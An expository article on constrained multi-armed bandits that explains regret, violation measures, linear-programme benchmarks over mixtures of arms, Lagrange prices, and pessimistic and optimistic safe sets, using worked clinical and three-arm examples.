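# Constrained multi-armed bandits: learning to maximise reward under unknown safety and resource limits

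## What a constrained bandit is and how its success is measured

A constrained multi-armed bandit is a problem in learning theory in which a learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options. Each choice brings a reward and a cost, and the learner must collect as much reward as it can while keeping the cost within a known limit. At the start it does not know each option's average reward or cost, and it can learn them only by trying the options. These trials count towards the total reward and cost, so a poor choice wastes a round and a costly one may breach the limit. The problem arises in medical trials, in online auctions where a bidder has a fixed budget, and in radio transmission under a power cap.

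### The ordinary bandit

Without the cost, this is the multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler choosing between slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay differently, so the options are called arms. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes a basic model with K arms and T rounds. In each round, the learner picks one arm and sees a reward between 0 and 1. Each arm has its own fixed reward distribution, from which every reward is drawn independently. The learner doesn't see the rewards the other arms would have given, so it has to sometimes pick arms that look inferior, because their low rewards so far may be due to chance.

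The usual measure of success is regret, the expected reward lost by comparison with playing the best arm every time. If μ* is the mean reward of the best arm and μ(a_t) the mean reward of the arm played in round t, then

R(T) = T·μ* − Σ μ(a_t), summed over the T rounds.

Suppose a clinic has two drugs, a strong one that cures 80% of patients and a mild one that cures 40%. Each patient given the mild drug adds 0.4 to the regret, whether or not that patient recovers.

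Slivkins proves that some regret is unavoidable, because every algorithm has expected regret of at least order √(KT) on some set of arms. The practical aim is regret that grows more slowly than T ("sublinear" regret), so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. For example, a regret of √T is 100 over 10,000 rounds (0.01 per round) and 1,000 over a million rounds (0.001 per round).

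### Adding a cost and a limit

Suppose now that both drugs have side effects. The strong drug causes them in 30% of patients and the mild drug in 10%, and the clinic's rules allow an expected rate of at most 20%. The doctor knows this limit but doesn't know either drug's recovery rate or side-effect rate. After treating each patient, the doctor observes whether the patient recovered and whether they had side effects.

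We can subtract the side effects from the cures and treat the problem as a simpler, ordinary bandit only if someone can state in advance how many cures a side effect is worth. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) point out in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* that a constrained problem treats reward and penalty differently, and that combining them into a single score would make the problem much easier.

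The learner can draw its arm from a mixture, which is a probability distribution over the arms, instead of committing to a single arm. *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (Bollini, Genalti and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition of safety for this case. Let x be the mixture, g the list of the arms' mean costs and α the limit. The mixture is safe if its expected cost, the average of the entries of g weighted by x, is at most α. If there are several kinds of cost, a safe mixture must meet the limit on each.

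| Choice in the clinic | Expected cures | Expected side effects | Safe at a limit of 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong drug | 0.8 | 0.3 | No |
| Mild drug | 0.4 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Each drug with probability ½ | 0.6 | 0.2 | Yes |

The even mixture is the best safe mixture because any more of the strong drug would push the side effects over 0.2. When the means are known, linear programming can find such a mixture. Regret in a constrained bandit is the shortfall from this benchmark of 0.6, not from the unattainable 0.8.

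Regret can therefore be negative. A doctor who gives everyone the strong drug beats the benchmark by 0.2 per patient, so the regret after 10,000 patients is −2,000, but the doctor also exceeds the limit by 0.1 per patient. Low regret thus means little unless the reader also knows the violation.

### Positive and net violation

Violation is the total amount by which expected cost exceeds the limit, and it can be calculated in two ways. Bollini and colleagues use positive violation, which adds up the excess in each round above the limit and counts every other round as zero. Net violation also subtracts the shortfall in each round below the limit. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (Singh, Gupta and Shroff, 2020) uses a net measure, cumulative cost minus T times the limit, for problems in which each choice also affects the situation the learner faces next.

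Net violation and positive violation can differ after only two rounds. Suppose the limit is 0.2 and the learner plays an arm with expected cost 0.4, then one with expected cost 0. The first round is 0.2 over the limit and the second is 0.2 under it, so net violation is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 and positive violation is 0.2 + 0 = 0.2. If the learner keeps alternating between these arms for 1,000 rounds in total, net violation is still 0 but positive violation reaches 100.

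The choice between net and positive violation depends on whether later caution can make up for earlier harm. A transmitter that uses too much power for a minute can use less in the next, so its owner may reasonably care about the average. A patient who suffers a side effect gains nothing from caution with the next patient. A guarantee on positive violation is stronger, because positive violation is never smaller than net violation, and recent work often adopts it. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026), for instance, bounds positive violation even when the costs do not come from fixed distributions.

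Positive violation depends on the expected cost of the mixture, not on which arm is drawn, so two policies with the same expected totals can have different positive violations. A doctor who tosses a coin for each patient to choose between the drugs has an expected side-effect rate of 0.2 every time and a positive violation of zero. A doctor who alternates strictly between them has rates of 0.3 and 0.1 in turn, and accumulates a positive violation of 50 over 1,000 patients. Both expect to give the strong drug to 500 patients and to see 200 side effects.

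### What the limit applies to

In some problems, the learner cannot meet the limit by averaging over a coin toss. If a regulator forbids any treatment with a side-effect rate above 20%, the doctor cannot use the strong drug even rarely. *An Asymptotically Optimal Strategy for Constrained Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Chang, 2018) studies this version, in which each arm is safe or unsafe by itself and the target is the best safe arm. Chang knew of no earlier work on this set-up. He measures success by whether the probability of picking a best safe arm approaches one over time, rather than by regret.

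The choice changes the benchmark, sometimes by a lot. In the clinic, the best safe arm is the mild drug, with 0.4 cures per patient. A doctor who prescribes only that drug has zero regret against the best safe arm, but a regret of 0.2 cures per patient against the best safe mixture, or 2,000 cures over 10,000 patients. Any comparison of regret figures from the two versions has to allow for this difference.

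Another variant limits the actual cost in each round instead of the expected cost. *Safety by Design* (2026) does this for a learner that chooses from a continuous range of actions. Such a limit suits a quantity like a dose or a voltage, but it works less well for the clinic, where a single side effect counts as a cost of 1 and would exceed a limit of 0.2.

### Soft, hard and budget constraints

Limits also differ in when they must hold. Under a soft constraint, the learner may exceed the limit while it is learning, as long as the total violation grows more slowly than T. The average violation per round then shrinks towards zero, as average regret does. Bollini and colleagues state soft constraints in terms of positive violation.

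Under a hard constraint, the expected cost must stay within the limit in every round, with high probability. In the first round, the learner has no data to show that any mixture is safe. Bollini and colleagues therefore assume that the learner already knows a mixture whose expected cost is strictly below the limit, and the value of that cost. They describe assumptions of this kind as necessary. The existence of such a mixture is called Slater's condition, and the gap between its expected cost and the limit is the safety margin. In the clinic, a doctor who already knew that the mild drug's side-effect rate was 0.1 could start with that drug and a margin of 0.1. Because the hard constraint applies to the mixture, some patients may still receive the strong drug.

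*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) uses "hard constraints" for three different settings, so a reader cannot tell from the term alone what an algorithm guarantees.

A budget constraint caps total consumption, and play stops when the budget runs out. Slivkins gives the example of a shop that experiments with prices while it has a limited stock to sell. If the clinic has 10,000 patients and enough hospital beds to treat 2,000 cases of side effects, a doctor who prescribes only the strong drug fills the beds after about 6,667 patients and cures about 5,333 of them. With the even mixture, the beds last for all 10,000 patients, and about 6,000 recover. The budget doesn't limit consumption in any single round, but high consumption ends play early, and the learner loses the reward it could have earned in the remaining rounds.

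Research on such constraints began with limits on averages and grew out of the theory of repeated games, particularly work by Blackwell (1956) and Hannan (1957) on how well a player can do against an arbitrary opponent. Mannor and Tsitsiklis, in *Online Learning with Constraints* (2006), and Mannor and colleagues (2009) sought the highest average reward subject to a limit on average cost, with wireless power as an example. They found that when the opponent influences the costs, no strategy can in general match the best constrained reward in hindsight. *Efficient Constrained Regret Minimization* (2012) gave bounds on both regret and average violation, and extended them to learners that see only partial feedback. Most methods for constrained bandits with fixed distributions came later. Fixed distributions make the task easier because what the learner finds out about an arm remains true.

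### Confidence widths

All these guarantees rest on knowing how far an average may be from the truth. Suppose the learner has n independent samples from one arm, each between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, implies that the average lies within

w = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. This w is the confidence width. With n = 100 and δ = 0.05 it is about 0.136. If 25 of the first 100 patients on the strong drug have side effects, the true rate could plausibly be anything from 0.11 to 0.39, and the doctor cannot yet tell whether the drug breaks the limit of 0.2. Halving the width takes four times as many samples, so 400 patients bring it down to 0.068.

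A bandit algorithm checks many averages over many rounds, and a 5% chance of error at each check would soon add up. Slivkins uses the width √(2 ln T / n), which is the formula above with δ = 2/T⁴. The chances of failure, summed over all arms and all sample sizes, then total less than 2/T². The smaller δ makes the interval wider, and for T = 10,000 the width after 100 samples is 0.43, about three times the earlier figure.

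### Methods that keep every arm

If we ignore side effects for now, the doctor only has to look for the drug that cures more people. An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) method assigns each arm the highest mean reward that is still consistent with the data. The best-known version is UCB1, which Auer and colleagues published in 2002. Slivkins presents it as follows.

1. Try each arm once.
2. For each arm, add the confidence width to the average reward so far.
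3. Play the arm with the highest sum, update its average and width, and return to step 2.

Suppose that T = 10,000, that 100 patients have had the strong drug and 25 the mild drug, and that the averages equal the true means. The strong drug scores 0.8 + 0.43 = 1.23 and the mild drug 0.4 + 0.86 = 1.26. The next patient gets the mild drug because so few have tried it. Two patients later, its score has dropped below 1.23 and patients get the strong drug again. If the averages stay at the true means, about 94 of the 10,000 patients get the mild drug. Its trials become rarer as its width shrinks, but no rule excludes it.

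The proof assumes that every average stays within its width of the true mean, which the choice of δ makes very likely. The arm that UCB1 plays has a score at least as high as the best arm's score, which is at least the best arm's true mean. The played arm's score exceeds its own true mean by at most two widths, so the reward lost in that round is at most twice the played arm's width. An arm with many samples has a small width and so cannot be much worse than the best. Summing these bounds over all rounds gives regret of order √(KT log T), close to the lower bound.

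### Methods that discard arms

Elimination methods drop an arm for good once it looks inferior. In successive elimination, which Slivkins traces to a 2002 paper by Even-Dar and colleagues, the learner samples all the surviving arms in turn. After each pass, it discards any arm whose confidence interval lies entirely below another arm's. With two drugs, the doctor alternates between them until the intervals separate, then prescribes the one with the higher interval to all remaining patients.

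With the same idealised averages and T = 10,000, the intervals separate when each width falls below 0.2, which takes 461 patients per drug. By then, elimination has lost about 184 cures by giving patients the mild drug, compared with about 38 for UCB1 over the whole run. Slivkins proves bounds of the same order for both methods, so the difference in this example lies in the constants. Elimination's advantages are that it has a simple schedule and requires few decisions.

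*Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, 2010) presents successive rejects, a method for a different goal. The learner has a fixed number of trials and is judged only on the arm it names at the end. With K arms, the method divides the trials into K − 1 phases. In each phase it samples the surviving arms equally, then discards the one with the lowest average, even if the confidence intervals still overlap. With two drugs and 100 patients, the doctor tries each drug on about 50 patients and then rejects the one with fewer cures.

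The regret proof for successive elimination relies on two things that the UCB1 proof either doesn't need or can replace more easily. The first is a single ranking of the arms by reward. As long as each arm's average reward stays within its confidence width of the true mean, the upper end of the best arm's interval can't fall below the lower end of another arm's, so the rule never discards the best arm. This holds because the best arm is defined as the one with the highest mean reward, which is what the intervals compare.

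The other is roughly equal sampling. While two arms' intervals overlap, their true means can differ by at most twice the sum of the two widths. The sample counts of surviving arms differ by at most one, so their widths are nearly equal and the bound shrinks as samples accumulate. With T = 10,000 and 1,000 samples each, the difference is at most 0.54. If the better arm had only 10 samples against the other's 1,000, the bound would be 2.99, which is uninformative because rewards lie between 0 and 1. The UCB1 proof doesn't need equal sampling, because it uses only the width of the arm just played.

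Bollini and colleagues cite both requirements as reasons for avoiding elimination in constrained problems. In the clinic, for example, a doctor who judged the drugs by cures alone would discard the mild drug, even though it makes up half of the best safe mixture.

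## Finding the best policy when the rewards and costs are known

If the learner knew every arm's mean reward and mean cost, it could calculate the best safe mixture without trying any arm. Regret is defined relative to this mixture, and several learning methods repeat the calculation with estimates in place of the true means.

### The linear programme

Let r be the list of the arms' mean rewards, g_i the list of their mean costs of kind i, and α_i the limit on that cost. A mixture x gives each arm a a probability x_a. Bollini and colleagues define the best safe mixture as the solution to this problem:

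maximise r·x

subject to g_i·x ≤ α_i for every limit i, x_a ≥ 0 for every arm a, and Σ x_a = 1.

The problem is a linear programme because the expected reward r·x and all the conditions are linear in x.

The following example has three arms and one limit of 0.5.

| Arm | Mean reward | Mean cost | Safe alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | No |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | Yes |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | Yes, exactly at the limit |

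The best single safe arm is C, with a reward of 0.6. The best safe mixture is to play A and B with probability ½ each, which gives an expected cost of (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5 and an expected reward of (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7. This mixture combines an arm that is unsafe alone with the arm that has the lowest reward, and it leaves out C.

In *Constrained Pure Exploration Multi-Armed Bandits with a Fixed Budget*, Faizal and Nair (2022) use "deceiver" for an unsafe arm, like A, whose reward is at least as high as the best safe arm's. They study how to find a single arm, so choosing a deceiver is always a mistake in their setting, but when the learner can mix arms, the best mix can include one.

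### Why two arms are enough

We can draw each arm as a point on a graph, with cost on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis. The mixtures of two arms lie on the straight line between their points, and the mixtures of all three arms fill the triangle between A, B and C. The limit is a vertical line at cost 0.5. The best safe mixture is the highest point of the triangle on or to the left of this line.

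The line from B to A crosses the limit at a reward of 0.7, directly above C, whose reward is 0.6. More arms would turn the triangle into a polygon with more sides, but the highest safe point would still be either a corner (one arm) or a point on a side (a mixture of two). So with one limit, the learner never needs to mix more than two arms.

Now suppose there are K arms and m limits. The safe mixtures form a polytope (a flat-sided shape), and a linear programme that has a solution always has one at a corner. At least K of the conditions hold with equality there. One is that the probabilities add up to one, and at most m are limits. At least K − 1 − m must therefore have the form x_a = 0, so at most m + 1 arms have a positive probability.

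Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues prove this bound for bandits in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2020). When there is one limit, they use the bound to compute their learner's mixture with a direct formula. *Convex Methods for Constrained Linear Bandits* (2023) extends the bound to problems where the learner chooses from any set of actions, including an infinite one. The proof first uses Carathéodory's theorem, by which any average of points in d dimensions is also an average of at most d + 1 of them, and then reduces the number of points from d + 1 to m + 1.

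The best mixture may need fewer arms. If the limit in the example were 0.9, A would be safe on its own and the learner would play only A. An extra arm can be necessary only if a limit is binding, meaning that the best mixture meets it exactly.

We can also solve small problems by comparing the rewards at the corners. In the example, the safe mixtures form a triangle whose corners are B alone, C alone, and the even mixture of A and B. Their rewards are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, so the even mixture is best. *Pure Exploration in Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2023) relies on the best mixture being at a corner, in a setting where the learner knows the constraints but not the rewards. The learner can list the corners in advance, but has to learn which one has the highest reward.

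If the costs are unknown, so are the corners. For example, if A's cost were 0.7 instead of 0.8, the best mixture would play A with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5. In *Pure Exploration for Constrained Best Mixed Arm Identification with a Fixed Budget*, Tang, Jain and colleagues (2024) therefore try to identify which arms the best mixture uses rather than its exact probabilities. They note that a learner can easily tune the probabilities once it has identified the right arms.

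### The price of the constraint

Suppose the clinic, or whoever sets the limit, raises it from 0.5 to 0.56. The learner can now play A with probability 0.6, and its expected reward rises from 0.70 to 0.74. It has gained 0.04 of reward from 0.06 of extra cost, which is ⅔ of a unit of reward per unit of cost. The same figure is the slope of the line from B to A:

λ = (0.9 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.2) = ⅔.

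Optimisation theory calls this the constraint's Lagrange multiplier. In the example, it is ⅔ for any limit between 0.2 and 0.8. Above 0.8 it is zero, because playing only A is then safe and raising the limit brings no further reward. *The Symmetry between Arms and Knapsacks* (Li, Sun and Ye, 2021) uses the general rule that, if the best solution is unique and non-degenerate, a limit has a positive multiplier exactly when it is binding.

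We can use the price λ to combine an arm's reward r and cost g into one number, the price-adjusted reward r − λ(g − α), where α is the cost limit. This subtracts λ from the reward for each unit of cost above the limit and adds λ for each unit below it.

- A: 0.9 − ⅔ × 0.3 = 0.7
- B: 0.5 + ⅔ × 0.3 = 0.7
- C: 0.6 − ⅔ × 0 = 0.6

We can also use these figures to prove that no safe mixture earns more than 0.7. A safe mixture's expected cost is at most α, so the adjustment never lowers its reward. Its adjusted reward is an average of the arms' adjusted rewards, none of which exceeds 0.7. The same argument gives an upper bound at any other non-negative price. At a price of zero, for example, the bound is A's reward, 0.9. The correct price gives the lowest bound, and finding it is the dual of the original linear programme.

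B belongs in the best mixture because the cost it leaves unused makes up for its lower reward. In each round, B earns 0.2 less than the benchmark of 0.7, but it leaves 0.3 of the permitted cost unused, which is worth 0.2 at a price of ⅔. C uses all of the permitted cost, so nothing offsets its shortfall of 0.1. Li and colleagues use this remaining shortfall, known as the reduced cost, in a regret bound for problems with budgets. Each play of an arm outside the best solution adds that arm's reduced cost to the bound.

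Li and colleagues also measure an arm's importance by solving the linear programme again without it. In the example, removing either A or B makes C alone the best choice and lowers the reward from 0.7 to 0.6, while removing C doesn't change the reward. They argue that this is the only way to gauge an arm's importance, because its value depends on the arms available to combine with it.

### What happens at a wrong price

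The ranking of the arms changes with the price.

| Price | A | B | C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 | B |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.60 | B |
| ⅔ | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | C |
| 1.2 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.60 | A |

C has an adjusted reward of 0.6 at every price because its cost equals the limit. B's adjusted reward is 0.5 + 0.3λ, which is below 0.6 when the price is under ⅓. A's is 0.9 − 0.3λ, which is below 0.6 when the price is over 1. So C ranks last only at prices between ⅓ and 1. Outside this range, the lowest-ranked arm is either A or B. The best mixture uses each of them half the time, so a learner that discarded either one could no longer earn 0.7.

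Even at the correct Lagrange multiplier, ⅔, A and B have the same adjusted reward, so a learner that used only the adjusted rewards could play A in every round. It also needs the limit to work out that it should play each arm with probability ½.

### Limits compared with fixed penalties

The alternative to a limit is to maximise a single score, r − w·g, with a fixed penalty weight w chosen in advance.

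In the example, this approach cannot reliably produce the best mixture. If the weight is below ⅔, A has the highest score, and the learner exceeds the limit by 0.3 every round. If the weight is above ⅔, B has the highest score, and the learner stays well within the limit but gives up 0.2 reward per round. At exactly ⅔, A, B and all their mixtures tie.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues against fixed penalties in deep learning, gives a similar example from calculus, which is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit between 0 and 1. With any penalty weight below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, which breaks the limit. With any weight above 1, it is at x = 0, where sin x is zero but cos x is as large as possible. With a weight of 1, both points are minima. No weight puts a minimum at the correct answer, where sin x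 equals the limit. The penalty fails less badly in the bandit example, where the best mixture is one of the tied options at the right weight, because the bandit problem with mixtures is convex and the calculus problem is not.

The right weight is also hard to find when the means are unknown. In the three-arm example, it depends on the rewards and costs of both A and B. When A's reward is 0.9, the right weight is ⅔, and a learner with a fixed weight of 0.6 always plays A, which is unsafe. If A's reward were 0.8, the right weight would be 0.5, and the same learner would always play B, which is over-cautious. The person choosing the weight can't tell in advance which will happen.

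Faizal and Nair raise this objection for investment portfolios, where analysts often combine expected return and variance into one score. They argue that there is usually no sound way to set the weight, and that the portfolio with the best score may return too little or carry too much risk. A limit avoids the problem because it is in the same units as the cost and doesn't depend on the other arms. It can also carry over to a new task, as Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022) found for driving preferences in *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*.

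Ramirez and colleagues also report that finding a suitable weight can take a lot of work. In one experiment, they needed seven training runs to find a weight that made a neural network use no more than half of its parameters. In another, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 weights across six orders of magnitude, and none came within one percentage point of the target. When they instead let the weight adjust during training, the classifier reached the target at 15 of the 20 adjustment speeds they tried. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that worked, so the experiment is evidence only that fixed weights are hard to tune. Trial and error would do more harm in a bandit problem, because every round spent on a bad weight adds to the regret or the violation.

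Their other objection is that penalty weights make accountability harder. Anyone can check whether a policy meets a stated limit, and raising the limit is a visible change. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can look like routine tuning.

Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may suit a mere preference, or a quantity with no clear threshold, better than a limit does. Under a limit of 0.5, a cost of 0.50 is acceptable and 0.51 is not, even if nobody cares much about the difference. The limit also gives the learner no reason to reduce the cost below 0.5. If reward and cost are both sums of money, the exchange rate between them is known and a penalty is the natural choice. A limit makes more sense when someone can state the acceptable level of cost but not how much reward they would give up to reduce it.

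### When every choice must be safe

If the limit applies to each arm the learner plays, as in Chang's version of the problem, the even mixture of A and B is not allowed. We rule out A as unsafe and choose C, the better of the two remaining arms.

Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, argue that clinical trials require this stricter rule, because alternating between ineffective placebos and effective but harmful doses does no good. In their example, one arm has a reward of ½ and a risk of 0, and the other has a reward of 1 and a risk of 1. The best mixture plays the risky arm with a probability equal to the risk limit. With a limit of 0.2 and 10,000 patients, about 2,000 would receive a treatment with five times the permitted risk.

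Their measure of regret reflects this concern by counting, for each round, the larger of the reward lost relative to the best safe arm and the amount by which the played arm's cost exceeds the limit. In the three-arm example, each round of A adds 0.3, B adds 0.1, and C adds nothing. The even mixture of A and B therefore adds 0.2 per round on average, and A's high reward does not reduce this.

With these three arms, the stricter rule lowers the learner's reward by 0.1 per round. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024) study both rules in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*. One of their examples for the stricter rule is a recommended item that attracts clicks but makes customers less likely to return. They warn that limiting the cost of each played arm often leads to overly conservative strategies, and recommend limiting the mixture's expected cost instead where the application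 permits it.

No fixed penalty makes C the best arm either. C scores lower than A at any weight under 1 and lower than B at any weight over ⅓, so at least one of them beats it at every weight.

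## Judging which arms are safe from noisy data

To set up the linear programme, the learner needs each arm's mean cost, but it has only averages of noisy samples. If it treats these averages as the true means, some safe choices look unsafe and some unsafe ones look safe. Bollini and colleagues warn that estimated costs can rule out high-reward mixtures in particular. This can happen in three ways, and more data reliably corrects only sampling error.

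### Valuable choices that look unsafe

Suppose an arm has an expected cost of 0.45, the limit is 0.5, and every observed cost is either 0 or 1. After 100 samples, the average is above 0.5 about 13% of the time, and a learner that relies on the average alone will then wrongly label the arm unsafe. After 400 samples, this happens about 2% of the time. The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of arms. With ten such arms and 100 independent samples of each, the learner will mislabel at least one about 76% of the time.

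More data doesn't settle whether a choice is labelled safe when its expected cost is exactly at the limit. In the three-arm example, the best mixture of A and B has an expected cost of exactly 0.5. The learner estimates this cost from its averages for A and B, and the estimate is about as likely to be too high as too low. With 100 yes-or-no samples of each arm, it exceeds the limit 46% of the time, typically by about 0.02. With 10,000 samples of each, it exceeds the limit 49.6% of the time, typically by about 0.002. Arm C has the same problem, because its expected cost is also 0.5.

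In *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022) study a learner that chooses from a continuous range of actions under unknown linear limits. After T rounds, the learner can locate the best action only to within about 1/√T. They prove that for every method there are therefore problems in which either the lost reward or the violation is at least of order √T, even though logarithmic regret would be possible if the limits were known. The difficulty largely disappears if violations below a fixed tolerance don't count. They argue that a tolerance is often reasonable in drug trials, where a slightly larger drop in an organ-function score has practically the same effect on health.

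A learner can also reject a valuable arm when its estimates are accurate. Arm A has an expected cost of 0.8, so after only 30 samples its average cost is above the limit with a probability of at least 99%. A is unsafe on its own, but the learner has to determine which mixtures of arms are safe. If it discards A, it can no longer play the best mixture and loses 0.1 of reward per round.

### Unsafe arms that look safe

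The opposite error is to label an unsafe arm safe. After 100 yes-or-no samples, an arm with an expected cost of 0.55 has a sample average at or below 0.5 about 18% of the time. If the learner then plays it for 1,000 rounds, those rounds add 50 to the violation.

A learner that mistakes an unsafe arm for a safe one tends to correct the error, because it sees another cost each time it plays the arm. After the opposite error, it may stop playing the arm and so collect no data that could reveal the mistake.

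How long an unsafe arm can mislead the learner depends on its reward as well as its cost. *Constrained regret minimization for multi-criterion multi-armed bandits* (Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan, 2020) classifies arms by comparing them with the best safe arm. The paper minimises a loss instead of maximising a reward, and limits the average loss in the worst outcomes instead of the mean cost, but the same classification applies here. The table adds a fourth arm, D, with a reward of 0.4 and a cost of 0.7.

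| Type | Safe alone? | Reward compared with the best safe arm | Example | Evidence against playing it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best safe arm | Yes | Equal | C | None |
| Inferior safe arm | Yes | Lower | B | Reward |
| Deceiver | No | At least as high | A | Cost |
| Inferior unsafe arm | No | Lower | D | Reward or cost |

The learner can rule out a deceiver only from cost data, because the deceiver's rewards are at least as good as those of the arm the learner should play. Kagrecha and colleagues give a method whose expected number of plays of a deceiver grows at most as log T divided by the square of its cost gap, the distance between its cost and the limit. For an inferior safe arm, the bound uses the square of the reward gap instead. For an inferior unsafe arm, the smaller of the two bounds applies, because either cost or reward data is enough to rule it out.

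These types are defined for a learner that wants a single arm. If the learner can mix arms and there is only one limit, the only unsafe arms that can belong to a best mixture are deceivers. This follows from the price-adjusted rewards in the previous section. Every arm in the best mixture has an adjusted reward equal to the mixture's reward, as A and B do at 0.7. The adjustment never raises an unsafe arm's reward, so an unsafe arm in the mixture must have an unadjusted reward at least as high as the mixture's. That makes it at least as high as the best safe arm's reward, a condition D doesn't meet. The argument fails with several limits, because an arm that breaks one limit may leave room under another.

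### Three estimated safe sets

Instead of labelling single arms, the learner can estimate the whole set of safe mixtures. Let g_a be arm a's mean cost, ĝ_a its average cost so far and w_a its confidence width. For one limit α, there are three natural estimates, each of which is a set of mixtures x:

- the plug-in safe set, where Σ x_a ĝ_a ≤ α
- the optimistic safe set, where Σ x_a (ĝ_a − w_a) ≤ α
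- the pessimistic safe set, where Σ x_a (ĝ_a + w_a) ≤ α.

Widths are never negative, so the pessimistic set always lies inside the plug-in set, which lies inside the optimistic set. To compare them with the true safe set, suppose that every average is within its width of the true mean. Then ĝ_a − w_a ≤ g_a ≤ ĝ_a + w_a for every arm. Probabilities are never negative either, so we can weight these inequalities by x_a and add them up:

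Σ x_a (ĝ_a − w_a) ≤ Σ x_a g_a ≤ Σ x_a (ĝ_a + w_a).

Every mixture in the pessimistic set is truly safe, because if the right-hand sum is at most α, so is the middle one. The optimistic set contains every truly safe mixture, since the left-hand sum is at most α whenever the middle one is. If each width fails with probability at most δ, both statements hold with probability at least 1 − Kδ for K arms and one limit.

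The optimistic set therefore includes every safe mixture but may also include unsafe ones, while the pessimistic set includes only safe mixtures but may leave some out. The plug-in set can both include unsafe mixtures and leave out safe ones.

Suppose the learner has 100 samples each of A and B and δ is 0.05, which gives a width of 0.136, and suppose the averages equal the true means. For each set, the table shows the highest probability with which the learner may play A if it plays B the rest of the time.

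| Safe set | Highest probability of A | True expected cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Plug-in | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Optimistic | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.79 |

With 10,000 samples of each arm, the pessimistic and optimistic figures for A move to 0.48 and 0.52.

If each arm's true cost is within w_a of its estimate ĝ_a, it is at most 2w_a above the optimistic estimate ĝ_a − w_a, so no mixture in the optimistic set exceeds the limit by more than twice its average width. But a learner that maximises reward tends to pick a mixture on the edge of the set, which Bollini and colleagues call the unsafest part. The plug-in set has a similar weakness. When the limit is binding, the mixture with the highest estimated reward usually has an estimated cost of exactly α, and its true cost may easily be higher.

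### Why the pessimistic set leaves out the best mixture

If the limit is binding, the best safe mixture x* has an expected cost of exactly α, so Σ x*_a g_a = α. To be in the pessimistic set, it must satisfy Σ x*_a (ĝ_a + w_a) ≤ α. We can substitute for α and rearrange this as

Σ x*_a (g_a − ĝ_a) ≥ Σ x*_a w_a.

The best mixture can be in the pessimistic set only if the averages understate its cost by its entire width. When each arm's average is within its width w_a of the true mean, this requires the average for every arm in the mixture to be too low by exactly w_a. Apart from that coincidence, the condition that makes the pessimistic set safe also excludes the best mixture.

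The set gets closer to the best mixture as the widths shrink. In the example, the set's best mixture earns 0.09 less than the optimum. This gap is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, ⅔, times the width, 0.136. With 10,000 samples of each arm, the gap is 0.009.

If the limit isn't binding, the problem goes away after enough samples. With a limit of 0.9, the best choice is to play only A, which has a cost of 0.8. If A's sample average is accurate, A enters the pessimistic set once its confidence width is at most 0.1, which takes 185 samples at the same δ.

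Pacchiano and colleagues describe this exclusion as the main obstacle to proving a regret bound for their learner, which plays only mixtures from the pessimistic set. The usual proof for an upper-confidence-bound method requires the best choice to be among the learner's options. They make the proof work without this condition by making the learner more optimistic about rewards than pessimistic about costs.

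### How many samples a label needs

Let Δ be the gap between an arm's expected cost and the limit. If the average is within its width of the true mean and the width is smaller than Δ, the average must be on the correct side of the limit. Setting the Hoeffding width equal to Δ gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2Δ²).

| Gap | Samples for a correct label with 99% probability |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 265 |
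| 0.05 | 1,060 |
| 0.01 | 26,492 |
| 0 | No number is enough |

The number of samples needed per arm grows as one over the square of the gap and depends much less on the number of arms. Labelling one arm with a gap of 0.05 correctly with 99% probability takes 1,060 samples. To label ten such arms correctly with 99% probability overall, the learner can use δ = 0.001 for each, which takes 1,521 samples per arm.

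Hoeffding's inequality also gives a loose bound. If the arm with an expected cost of 0.45 always costs either 0 or 1, the actual chance that its average cost is above 0.5 after 1,060 samples is only about 0.05%.

But the learner doesn't know the gap, so it can't tell after 1,060 samples that the label is right. It can certify the arm as safe only when the whole confidence interval is at or below the limit. The average may be too high by as much as one width, and the interval extends another width above the average, so the width must fall to half the gap to guarantee certification with 99% probability. That takes 4,239 samples. If the learner checks after every sample, it needs wider intervals and therefore more data.

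The number of samples needed grows with one over the gap squared, and a better test can't avoid this. Gangrade, Saligrama and colleagues (2024) point out in *Testing the Feasibility of Linear Programs with Bandit Feedback* that this holds even if the learner knows which action and which limit to check, knows the exact size of the gap, and only has to find out which side of the limit the action is on.

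One example is a manager who hires online workers and wants as much work as possible at an acceptable quality. There are few excellent workers, so the manager also has to use some who are close to the quality threshold, and these take the longest to check. Confirming that at least one worker meets the threshold is much quicker, because the best worker is the furthest above it. Showing that nobody meets it is harder, since the manager has to rule out every worker.

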